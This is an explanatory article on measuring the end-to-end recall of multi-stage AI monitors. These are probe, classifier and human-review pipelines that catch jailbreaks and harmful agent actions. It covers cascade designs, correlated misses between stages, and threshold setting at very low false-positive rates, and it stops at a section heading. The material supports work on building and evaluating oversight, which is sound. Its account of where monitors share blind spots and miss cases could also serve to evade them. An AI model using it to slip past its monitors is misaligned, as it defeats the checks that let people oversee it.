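# Measuring the end-to-end recall of multi-stage AI monitors at very low false-positive rates

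## What a multi-stage monitor is and how its performance is described

A multi-stage monitor checks an AI system's traffic (users' prompts, the model's replies and the actions of AI agents) for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, with each stage using more resources per item than the last. A detector that needs little compute checks everything, and a model that needs more compute checks whatever the detector scored as suspicious. In some pipelines, a person then reviews whatever the model could not clear. AI companies use such monitors to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful material out of a model despite its safety training.

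People who rely on a monitor like this want to know what share of harmful cases the whole pipeline catches. That share is hard to measure because harmful cases are rare, the pipeline may flag no more than one exchange in a thousand, and nobody examines most of what it lets through.

### Why screening starts cheap

A language model could do the whole job alone, at a price. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. Nearly all of that money would go on reading harmless exchanges. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost of a two-stage alternative as

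cost per exchange = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage once and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful exchanges out because there are too few of them to affect the bill. If the second stage costs 100 times as much as the first and f is 5%, the pair costs 6 units per exchange, where the expensive model alone would cost 100. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, has a direct check on that simplification. Its cascade sends an agent's step to a language model when simple pattern-matching rules cannot settle it. Raising the rate of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% moved the share of escalated steps only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

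The usual first stage is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that developers train to detect signs of harm in those numbers. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They had earlier tried a small language model as the first stage, which used about a third as much compute as the second stage on the same amount of text. The second stage then processed only about 10% of traffic, so the first stage accounted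 for about 77% of the total compute.

The second stage is normally a language-model classifier, which scores the text of the exchange. Human reviewers come last because their time is the scarcest. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports daily counts from a pipeline that monitors computer logs for intrusions. The 422,509 events produced 4,732 detector signals, 85 merged alerts went to a language model, and analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts. The detectors took 11 microseconds per event. The language model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds, depending on which of two models the researchers used.

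The first stage is less accurate because it uses little computation, but it can tolerate false alarms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that its pipeline escalates an exchange flagged by the first stage instead of refusing it, so a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation and the user never notices.

### How the stages connect

In a serial cascade, the stages run in turn and the pipeline flags a case only if every stage flags it, so a harmful case gets through if any stage misses it. In a parallel stack, every detector sees every case and any of them can flag it, so harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Medicine and veterinary science have long used both rules. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection in Dairy Cattle*, for example, counts a herd as positive under serial reading only if both tests are positive, and under parallel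 reading if either is. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how public-health programmes that test serially for infections such as HIV typically start with a very sensitive test, then give a more specific one to people who test positive. The terms are not always used this way. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* uses "parallel" for a protocol that needs two positive results from two tests, which gives the same verdicts as a serial cascade but requires running both tests on every case.

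Most AI monitors are cascades, and their designers have combined the stages in three main ways. The simplest is to screen and escalate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set one threshold on the first-stage probe's score, treat everything below it as harmless, and let the second stage decide the rest. The probe's score is not used again, so an exchange that barely crossed the threshold is handled the same way as one the probe scored as almost certainly harmful.

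Another design defers only a middle band of scores. Kramár and colleagues define it for a probe paired with a Gemini model, with two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ and a probe score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, let the exchange through;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model, whose verdict stands;
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the exchange at once.

This avoids running the expensive model on cases with the lowest and highest probe scores. The monitor is then not strictly a serial cascade, because the probe alone can flag a case that scores above τ₂, and the expensive model does not check those cases for false positives.

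The remaining design escalates and then takes a weighted average of both stages' scores. In Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final score of an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's (a logit is a score on the log-odds scale, where zero means even odds). If an exchange has a probe logit of +3 and a classifier logit of −2, the average is 1.65 − 0.90 = +0.75, so a pipeline with its final threshold at zero flags it. The screen-and-escalate design, with the classifier's threshold at zero, would have cleared it. Averaging helps to the extent that the two stages make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probe scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

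Designers can mix these. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, escalate the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the two stages' scores. Half of the examples in their evaluation datasets were positive, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic, where perhaps one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, the median exchange is ordinary. A band around it would send the wrong cases to the second stage, so anyone using the method there would have to move the band.

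Whatever the design, a harmful exchange with a low enough first-stage score never reaches the stronger model.

### A worked example

Suppose a service uses a screen-and-escalate cascade to monitor 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful and the rest benign. The first stage escalates 5% of the benign exchanges (about 500,000) and 95% of the harmful ones (950). The second stage flags 1% of the benign exchanges that reach it (about 5,000) and 90% of the harmful ones (855). The cascade therefore misses 50 harmful exchanges at the first stage and 95 at the second. These figures are invented but plausible. Anthropic's production probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

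| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that is harmful | 0.01% |
| Escalation rate | Share of all traffic that the first stage sends on | 5.0% |
| Conditional stage recall | Share of the harmful cases reaching a stage that it passes on or flags | 95%, then 90% |
| End-to-end recall | Share of harmful cases that the complete pipeline flags | 85.5% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 14.5% |
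| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign cases that a stage, or the whole pipeline, flags | 0.05% for the pipeline |
| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the complete pipeline flags | 0.059% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 14.6% |
| Audit rate | Share of all traffic that people, or a final expensive reviewer, can examine | Depends on staffing |

Recall is calculated over harmful cases and FPR over benign ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the miss rate as FN / (TP + FN) and the false-alarm rate as FP / (TN + FP), where TP and FN are the harmful cases that the monitor caught and missed, and FP and TN are the benign cases that it flagged and passed. In the example, the miss rate is 145 / 1,000 and the false-alarm rate is 5,000 / 9,999,000. Counting only the 950 harmful exchanges that reached the second stage would give that stage's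 recall of 90% instead of the cascade's recall of 85.5%.

Recall also depends on each stage's threshold, the score at which it acts. Lowering a threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, and researchers often summarize it by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random benign one, with ties counting half. AUROC is a poor guide for a monitor that must keep its FPR very low, because most of the area lies at higher FPRs. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations (ones that could have serious real-world consequences) and the best language model caught 55%. The same probes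 caught far more at an FPR of 20% to 40%, which would be too high for refusing users but may be acceptable for a first filter.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues plot FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A cascade has at least two thresholds, and many combinations of threshold values give the same overall FPR but different recalls, so describing it with a single curve requires a rule for moving the thresholds together.

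### Budgets, prevalence and precision

A deployer rarely starts from a desired precision. It has so many reviewers, who can read so many cases. If they are to examine everything the pipeline flags, the numbers have to satisfy

audit rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

In the example, this is 0.0001 × 0.855 + 0.9999 × 0.0005, or about 0.0585%, which is about 5,855 reviews. A team that can audit 0.1% of traffic could do all of these reviews and more.

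Papers state the budget as a limit on either FPR or all flagged traffic. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, defend the FPR version because a deployer can set the threshold from the scores of benign traffic alone, without knowing how much misuse there is. They add that the two limits coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare and most flagged cases are benign. At very low FPRs, this holds only if misuse is rare compared with the FPR, not just in absolute terms. In the example, only one exchange in ten thousand is harmful and the cascade's FPR is 0.05%, but the cascade flags 5,855 cases, more than the 5,000 that a team able to audit exactly 0.05% of traffic could read.

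Precision depends on prevalence even when the monitor stays the same. If the number of harmful exchanges falls from 1,000 to 100, the cascade catches about 86 of them and still raises 5,000 false alarms, so precision drops from about 15% to under 2%. On a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, the same cascade's precision exceeds 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues reject the F1 score, a common summary that combines precision with recall, because the people who build a benchmark choose its prevalence and set it far above any found in live traffic.

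### What counts as one case

Each rate above can be calculated over messages, exchanges, whole conversations or accounts, and the choice changes the numbers considerably. Pramod and colleagues' monitors score an agent's run at successive messages and flag the run once any score reaches the threshold. The run's score is in effect its highest message score, so a longer run gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

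If false alarms were independent, the example's FPR of 0.05% per exchange would give a benign conversation of 20 exchanges a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, and a benign account that sends 1,000 exchanges a 39% chance. Real false alarms cluster, because someone who works in a microbiology laboratory, for example, will trigger a biology classifier repeatedly. Clustering lowers both figures, but the per-account rate would still usually be far above the per-exchange rate. Recall also depends on the unit of measurement, because a conversation with several harmful exchanges gives the monitor several chances to catch it.

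Published comparisons can mix units. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% for the newer production system is a share of queries. Anthropic's announcement compares the two as an 87% drop, which is therefore not a like-for-like figure. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries, much closer to 0.05%. Its thresholds may have differed from the original's, so the change of unit may not explain all of the gap between 0.38 and 0.073. Anyone reporting recall at a given FPR needs to choose one unit first and use it for the harmful cases, the benign cases and the review budget.

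### Counts from small samples

The example has a known recall because somebody made it up. A real team has to estimate recall from a sample. Suppose testers run 100 harmful exchanges through the cascade and it flags 85. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, marks off the recalls that are compatible with that result. Its lower end is the recall at which 85 or more flags would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the recall at which 85 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For x flags in n trials,

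P(X ≥ x | p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ x | p_upper) = 0.025

where X is the number of flags that a binomial distribution with that recall would produce. Here the interval runs from about 76% to 91%. With 855 flags out of 1,000 it narrows to between 83% and 88%. "Exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial distribution itself and not the bell-curve approximation, which fails when a proportion is close to zero or one and the sample is small. Miss rates and false-positive rates are often in that region. The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to a net 19 conversations in 5,000, and 19 out of 5,000, read as a plain count, has an exact interval from 0.23% to 0.59%.

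When the event never happens in the sample, a simple rule gives an upper bound on its probability. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The bound is one-sided, whereas the two-sided interval described above leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

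A monitor that raises no false alarms on 6,000 benign exchanges supports the claim that its FPR is below 0.05%, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 benign exchanges with no false alarms. Similarly, a cascade that catches all 50 harmful test cases may still have a miss rate of 6%.

All of this assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success, and test sets for monitors often break that assumption. Twenty rewordings of one harmful request tend to be caught or missed together. A test set of 100 harmful exchanges, made by rewording each of five requests 20 times, may therefore hold little more information than five independent trials. Catching five out of five is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a miss rate as high as 45%.

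## How misses and false alarms combine across stages

Because a two-stage serial cascade flags only what both stages flag, its end-to-end recall is

R = P(stage 1 flags | harmful) × P(stage 2 flags | harmful and stage 1 flagged)

Each further stage adds a factor, calculated over the harmful cases that all earlier stages flagged. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly, however the stages' errors are related. In the worked example, R = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

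### Recalls from separate tests

Teams often measure the probe's recall, r₁, and the classifier's recall, r₂, separately on the same set of harmful exchanges, so the classifier is also tested on exchanges that the probe would have dropped. Multiplying r₁ by r₂ gives the cascade's recall only if the classifier is as likely to flag a harmful exchange that the probe caught as one that the probe missed. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a strong assumption.

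The usual way for it to fail is positive dependence, where the stages tend to catch the same cases and miss the same cases. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, the second test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is then higher among cases that the first test flagged and lower among those it missed. Suppose the classifier alone flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, made up of 880 of the 950 that the probe escalates and 20 of the 50 that it drops. The cascade's recall is 88.0%, and multiplying 95% by 90% understates it by 2.5 points. That gap is the covariance between the two stages' verdicts on harmful cases. A study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, writes the serial rule with this correction included:

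R = r₁r₂ + c

where c is the covariance, which is zero under independence.

The opposite mistake is to treat the classifier's recall in the cascade's own records as its recall in general. Those records cover only escalated cases, so in this example they would give a recall of 880 out of 950, or 92.6%, for a classifier that catches 90% of all harmful exchanges. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that when only some patients in a study take the second test, estimates are generally biased if the analysis ignores how those patients came to take it.

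### Limits that hold under any dependence

A team that knows r₁ and r₂, and nothing about how the errors overlap, can still put limits on the cascade's recall:

max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

The upper limit holds because the cascade cannot catch more cases than its weaker stage does. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* applies the same limit to the covariance, which cannot exceed min(r₁, r₂) − r₁r₂. The lower limit comes from adding up the misses. The cascade's recall is lowest when no case is missed by both stages, because each miss by either stage then loses a different case.

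With stage recalls of 95% and 90%, a two-stage cascade misses at most 15% of positives, so its recall is between 85% and 90%. Adding a third stage with 80% recall raises the maximum share missed to 35% and widens the recall range to between 65% and 80%. If the stages' misses were independent, recall would be 85.5% for two stages and 68.4% for three, close to the bottom of each range. Multiplying the stage recalls therefore underestimates a serial cascade's recall at those thresholds if the errors are positively dependent.

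When stages have complementary strengths, the cascade's recall is lower than it would be if their misses were independent. If a probe is weak on chemistry and a classifier is weak on computer intrusion, each misses harmful cases that the other would have flagged, and the cascade loses both sets.

These limits apply only if both recalls were measured on the same population of harmful cases. If the probe's 95% was measured on plainly worded requests and the classifier's 90% on jailbreaks, the cascade's recall on either population could fall outside the limits.

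### False alarms and the thresholds a budget allows

The same algebra applies to benign cases, with false-positive rates in place of recalls. Suppose the probe flags 5% of benign exchanges and the classifier, run alone on the same traffic, flags 1%. If their false alarms are independent, the cascade flags 0.05%. If the probe escalates every benign exchange that the classifier would flag, the cascade flags 1%. On the worked example's 9,999,000 benign exchanges, the cascade would raise about 5,000 false alarms in the first case and about 100,000 in the second.

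Full overlap changes the recall by 4.5 percentage points and raises the FPR by 0.95 points. The change in FPR is smaller, but a deployer with an FPR budget of 0.05% cannot accept it. Some overlap is likely, because the vocabulary in a harmless input, such as a student's question about how a virus replicates, could trigger both detectors.

The deployer has to raise a threshold to get back within budget, and this is how dependence between the stages on benign exchanges lowers recall. Suppose the classifier's scores for harmful and benign exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, with a recall of 90% at an FPR of 1%. If the stages' false alarms overlap completely, the classifier must meet the 0.05% budget alone. Its recall at that FPR is about 62%, so the cascade can catch at most that share of harmful exchanges. With both thresholds fixed, dependence could have changed recall by at most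 five points. The bell curves are an assumption and real scores will give other numbers, but a serial cascade can lose far more recall from raising thresholds to offset overlapping false alarms than from overlapping misses.

Because benign traffic is plentiful, a deployer can run the whole cascade on it and measure the combined FPR directly, without guessing how much the stages' false alarms overlap.

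### What the second stage adds to the evidence

Another way to write a cascade's performance brings recall and false alarms together. A detector's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its FPR, and it determines how far a flag shifts the odds that a case is harmful:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / FPR)

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use the ratio of recall to FPR to analyse automated scorers that decide whether a simulated attack on an AI system succeeded. They suppose that a pattern-matching scorer has a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 (a ratio of 3). If 5% of attempts really succeed, only about 14% of the successes it reports are genuine. If a judge with a recall of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.1 (a ratio of 8.5) then checks those reported successes, the combined ratio is 3 × 8.5 = 25.5 and precision rises to 57%. These figures are predictions from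 a mathematical model, and multiplying the ratios requires the scorer and the judge to err independently.

Without independence, the second ratio has to be calculated among the cases that the first stage flagged:

combined ratio = (r₁ / f₁) × P(stage 2 flags | harmful, stage 1 flagged) / P(stage 2 flags | benign, stage 1 flagged)

where f₁ is the first stage's FPR. In the worked example the ratios are 19 for the first stage and 90 for the second, which turn prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into a precision of 14.6%. Now let the second stage's false alarms, 1% of all benign traffic, fall entirely within the 5% that the first stage escalates. The second stage then flags 20% of the benign exchanges it receives. With recall held at 85.5%, its ratio drops from 90 to 4.5, and the cascade's precision drops below 1%.

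A second stage that copies the first on every case has a ratio of 1 and adds only cost. Noumi and colleagues give 1 as the limit when errors are fully shared, but they define sharing as the judge copying the first stage only on the inputs that the first stage got wrong. Under that definition, the judge confirms every false alarm and rejects 15% of the genuine successes, so the ratio is 0.85 and the cascade is worse than the scorer alone. Both definitions support their advice that two prompts to the same underlying model make a poor cascade, and that the second stage should come from a different provider, use different evidence or apply a rule.

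### Bands and averaged scores

The chain rule needs an extra term for a cascade that defers only a middle band of probe scores. Let a be the share of harmful cases that score at or above τ₂, which the probe flags alone, and b the share that fall in the band. If the language model flags a share q of the harmful cases in the band, then

R = a + b × q

Medicine has a near equivalent, which Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the extreme". Only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test, and a positive result on either test counts as a positive overall.

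Suppose 60% of harmful cases score above the band, 35% fall in it and 5% fall below, and the language model has 90% recall on all harmful cases. If its recall were also 90% within the band, the cascade's recall would be 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 91.5%. But the band holds the cases that were ambiguous to the probe, and many of them may be ambiguous to the language model too. If it catches 80% of them, the cascade's recall is 88%. Multiplying by the language model's overall recall can therefore overstate the cascade's recall in this design, even though the two detectors' errors are positively dependent, because the probe has already flagged most of the cases that are easy for the language model. If nothing is known about the overlap, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

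The FPR has the same form, a₀ + b₀ × q₀, with each share taken over benign cases. The language model cannot reduce the FPR below a₀, so for an FPR budget of 0.05%, τ₂ must be high enough that well under 0.05% of benign traffic scores above it.

Averaging the two scores takes more work, because the second stage no longer has a fixed threshold. If the cascade escalates a case when its probe score s₁ reaches t₁, and flags it when w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂ reaches t, then the classifier's score s₂ has to satisfy

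s₂ ≥ (t − w × s₁) / (1 − w)

With Anthropic's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and a final threshold of zero, an exchange with a probe logit of +1 needs a classifier logit of at least −1.22. One with a probe logit of +3 needs only −3.67. The chain rule still holds in the form

R = P(s₁ ≥ t₁ | harmful) × P(average ≥ t | harmful and s₁ ≥ t₁)

but the classifier's recall at its own threshold appears nowhere in it. Nor can a team multiply the probe's recall by the recall of the averaged score on all harmful cases. The average contains the probe's score, so the two are dependent by construction. The team needs both scores for each test case.

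The benefit of averaging depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores' random errors. If those errors are equally large, the variance of the averaged score's error is (0.505 + 0.495ρ) times the variance of either score's error. The typical error shrinks by 29% at ρ = 0 and does not shrink at ρ = 1.

### The reversal in parallel stacks

A parallel stack of two detectors misses only what both of them miss, so its recall is

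R = 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c]

so a positive covariance, which raises a serial cascade's recall, lowers a parallel stack's. The table applies both rules to detectors with recalls of 95% and 90% and FPRs of 5% and 1%. "Overlap" means the extent to which the two detectors flag the same cases.

| | Least possible overlap | Independent | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial recall | 85% | 85.5% | 90% |
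| Serial FPR | 0% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Parallel recall | 100% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Parallel FPR | 6% | 5.95% | 5% |

Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, found that positive dependence between tests lowers sensitivity when either positive result counts, and lowers specificity (one minus the FPR) when both must be positive. Dependence most increases the error that occurs only when both detectors are wrong. In a serial cascade, where both detectors must flag an input, that error is the false alarm, which can become 20 times as common. In a parallel stack, where one flag is enough, it is the miss, which can rise tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%.

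Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured false alarms from seven parallel safeguards around an open-weight chat model, using 100 harmless prompts. Any one safeguard could stop a reply. If the safeguards had refused independently, the combined system would have refused 81% of the prompts. Their refusals overlapped, so it refused 60%. With complete overlap it would have refused 39%, the rate of the most cautious safeguard alone.

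When all seven safeguards ran together, they refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven alter the prompt or the way the model answers, so they change what the others receive. The formulas in this section cover only detectors that score the same fixed text, so they do not apply to a pipeline in which one component rewrites another's input.

### Measured dependence among monitors of agent actions

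Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far errors overlap among monitors that check an AI agent's proposed action before it runs. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, drawn from three collections, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 call for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates. One monitor is a layer of 174 text-matching rules. The other four, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, are language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the monitors, so the results describe these collections and don't measure protection against an attacker.

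Each monitor could allow an action, warn, block it or send it to a person for review. A case sent for review could be considered either caught or missed, so Yang reports every result under both definitions. PRIMARY counts it as caught, and STRICT counts it as missed because nothing stopped the action.

Under PRIMARY, two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 1.1% of the actions, but they missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%. It and one of those judges missed the same 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

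These results are for a parallel stack, where a block from one judge is enough. The same counts give the recall of a serial pair, where both judges must fire. The pair would miss every action that either judge missed, which is 59 + 59 − 29 = 89. Its recall would be 471 out of 560, or 84.1%, compared with 80.0% if their misses were independent. The overlap in misses would therefore add four points to the serial pair's recall, although it makes the parallel stack's miss rate nearly five times as high as predicted under independence.

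Yang converts joint misses into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two Claude judges, n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32, so the second judge is worth about a third of an independent layer. Two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score exactly 1. If the miss rates differ, the minimum is higher, because the pair can never miss more than its better member, so Yang prints this floor next to each result.

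| Pair, in parallel | Equivalent layers, PRIMARY | Equivalent layers, STRICT | Floor, STRICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek model, and its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34 under STRICT. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found strong dependence among high-accuracy judges from different providers. They estimate that ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine judges are equivalent to 2.18. Both figures fit the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0.21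 for the ten judges, 0.39 for the nine). The formula describes how much averaging the votes reduces noise, so neither figure is comparable with Yang's, which describes how often all the judges miss at once. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong at once on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The results depended heavily on how a miss was defined. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, far more than any other monitor, so its miss rate was 1.4% under PRIMARY, which counts referrals as catches, and 9.8% under STRICT, which counts them as misses. Added to the three Claude judges, it appeared to catch 21 more actions, but 8 of those were only referrals. Yang counts five conclusions that reversed with the definition. PRIMARY suits a pipeline whose reviewers examine every referred case, but the study had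 no human stage to check whether they do. If referrals exceed the audit rate, some of them are misses in practice.

The value of improving one stage depends on how the stages are connected. In Yang's results, adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's STRICT miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. On the collection where the new rules mattered most, all four judges had already caught every action that the rules newly caught (17 under PRIMARY). A parallel stack, where any stage can flag an action, therefore gains nothing from the new rules. A serial pair, where the rules and a judge must both flag an action, would gain all 17, out of 87 harmful actions in that collection.

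The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions. Six of those were on the same actions, whereas independence predicts about one. A serial pair of the two would therefore have an FPR of 2.4%, roughly five times the 0.5% expected under independence. All six actions were commands that looked like data theft or network probing. Yang declines to rely on so few cases, and the other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules. The result suggests that false alarms can be correlated across stages, but it is little evidence of how often they are.

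The evidence that rules and judges fail separately is also weaker than the table suggests. Yang's registered test did not establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. The odds ratios between their errors were compatible with moderate dependence in either direction. Within each of the three collections, the uncertainty ranges for rule pairs and judge pairs overlap. On a set of risky code snippets from another research team, where every monitor missed most cases, the rule pairs fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Whether or not they fail separately from the judges, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in the collection they were not written for.

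### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

Detectors can miss the same cases because they work alike or because some cases are hard for any detector, and joint error rates cannot separate these explanations. For example, the two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and both missed 5.2%. This could happen if 21% of the actions are hard, and each judge catches every easy action but independently misses half of the hard ones. Each judge would then miss 10.5%, and both would miss 0.21 × 0.25 = 5.25%. It could also happen if the judges share a blind spot covering 4.8% of the actions and each independently misses 6% of the rest. Each would again miss 10.5%, and both would miss 5.1%. With 560 cases, the difference between 5.25% and 5.1% is too small to tell which explanation is right.

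Researchers try to separate difficulty from shared blind spots by scoring how hard each case is and comparing errors among cases of similar difficulty. Yang scored difficulty by how many of the other monitors missed the case. When the score used the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses under PRIMARY and 62% under STRICT. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these shares to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor measure of what judges find hard. Even with more data, this method would count a blind spot shared by all the judges as difficulty, because the judges used to score difficulty would miss those cases too.

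To avoid this, Alotaibi and Ahmed scored the difficulty of each of 100 harmful requests by how often an attack succeeded against the bare model, without any safeguard. On one model, accounting for difficulty reduced the correlation between safeguards by 71%, from 0.59 to 0.17. On a second model, which refused far more readily, the reduction was only 34%. They tuned the attack to each safeguard separately, so these correlations measure whether safeguards failed on the same requests, not on identical prompts. Even with this cleaner measure, the share of the correlation that difficulty accounts for differed between models, so a team can't assume that either figure applies to its own monitor.

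Calculating the recall of an existing cascade does not require knowing why the stages' errors are correlated, because the chain rule uses only the second stage's recall on the harmful cases that the first stage escalates. The cause matters when a team chooses a new second stage, because a different kind of detector may remove a shared blind spot but will not help much with cases that are hard for every detector. It also matters when the mix of cases changes. In the account with hard and easy actions, the judges' errors are correlated only because the test set contains both kinds. On hard actions alone, each judge would miss half, their errors would be uncorrelated, and a serial pair's recall would be 25% instead of 84%.

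## Setting thresholds at false-positive rates of 1% and below

A recall figure means little without its false-positive rate (FPR), since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Suppose a monitor's scores for benign exchanges follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful exchanges follow one with a mean of 3.5 and the same standard deviation. Its recall is 99% at an FPR of 10%, 88% at 1%, 66% at 0.1% and 58% at 0.05%. The examples below use these illustrative distributions to show how an error in the FPR becomes an error in the recall.

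### Which rate to fix

The FPR and the recall reported with it must both be measured on the whole pipeline. In the worked example, the 95% recall is for the first stage alone and the 0.05% FPR is for the full cascade, so the two figures together don't describe the performance of either one.

The FPR also has to be measured on benign traffic similar to what the monitor will screen. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that often look harmful, in their benign test set, and they expected FPRs on that set to be much higher than on ordinary use. A threshold that flags 0.1% of such prompts would flag much less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The deployer would then lose recall, because a lower threshold could catch more harmful traffic while keeping the FPR on ordinary traffic within 0.1%.

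A team without labels can fix the flag rate instead of the FPR, by raising the threshold until the pipeline flags 0.1% of all live traffic. The FPR is then below 0.1%, provided that the pipeline flags a larger share of harmful cases than of benign ones. However, recall falls as misuse becomes more common. With the bell curves and a prevalence of 0.01%, recall is 65%, nearly the same as when the FPR is fixed at 0.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, harmful cases make up more than half of the flags, the FPR falls to about 0.04%, and recall falls to 57%.

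The audit rate can replace the flag rate only if reviewers read every flagged case. Suppose the pipeline flags 0.1% of traffic, reviewers can read half of that, and nothing happens to the cases they don't read. If they pick cases at random, they see half the harmful ones, and recall drops from 66% to 33%. If they read the highest-scoring half, they have in effect raised the threshold, and recall is about 58%.

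### How loosely ten false alarms fix a threshold

Suppose a team collects 10,000 benign exchanges and sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it, for an observed FPR of 0.1%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true FPR is about 0.05% to 0.18%. On the bell curves, the monitor's recall is 58% at the lower end and 72% at the upper end. The recall the team reports "at 0.1% FPR" could therefore be several points too high or too low. Even an unlimited supply of harmful test cases would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes entirely from the benign sample.

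The true FPR will also exceed the 0.1% limit about 58% of the time if the team picks the lowest threshold that leaves no more than ten of the 10,000 above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed the same problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and chose the lowest threshold with an observed FPR of at most 5% in each dataset. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of them. Averaging the observed FPR over five subsets of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help.

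### Thresholds with a guarantee

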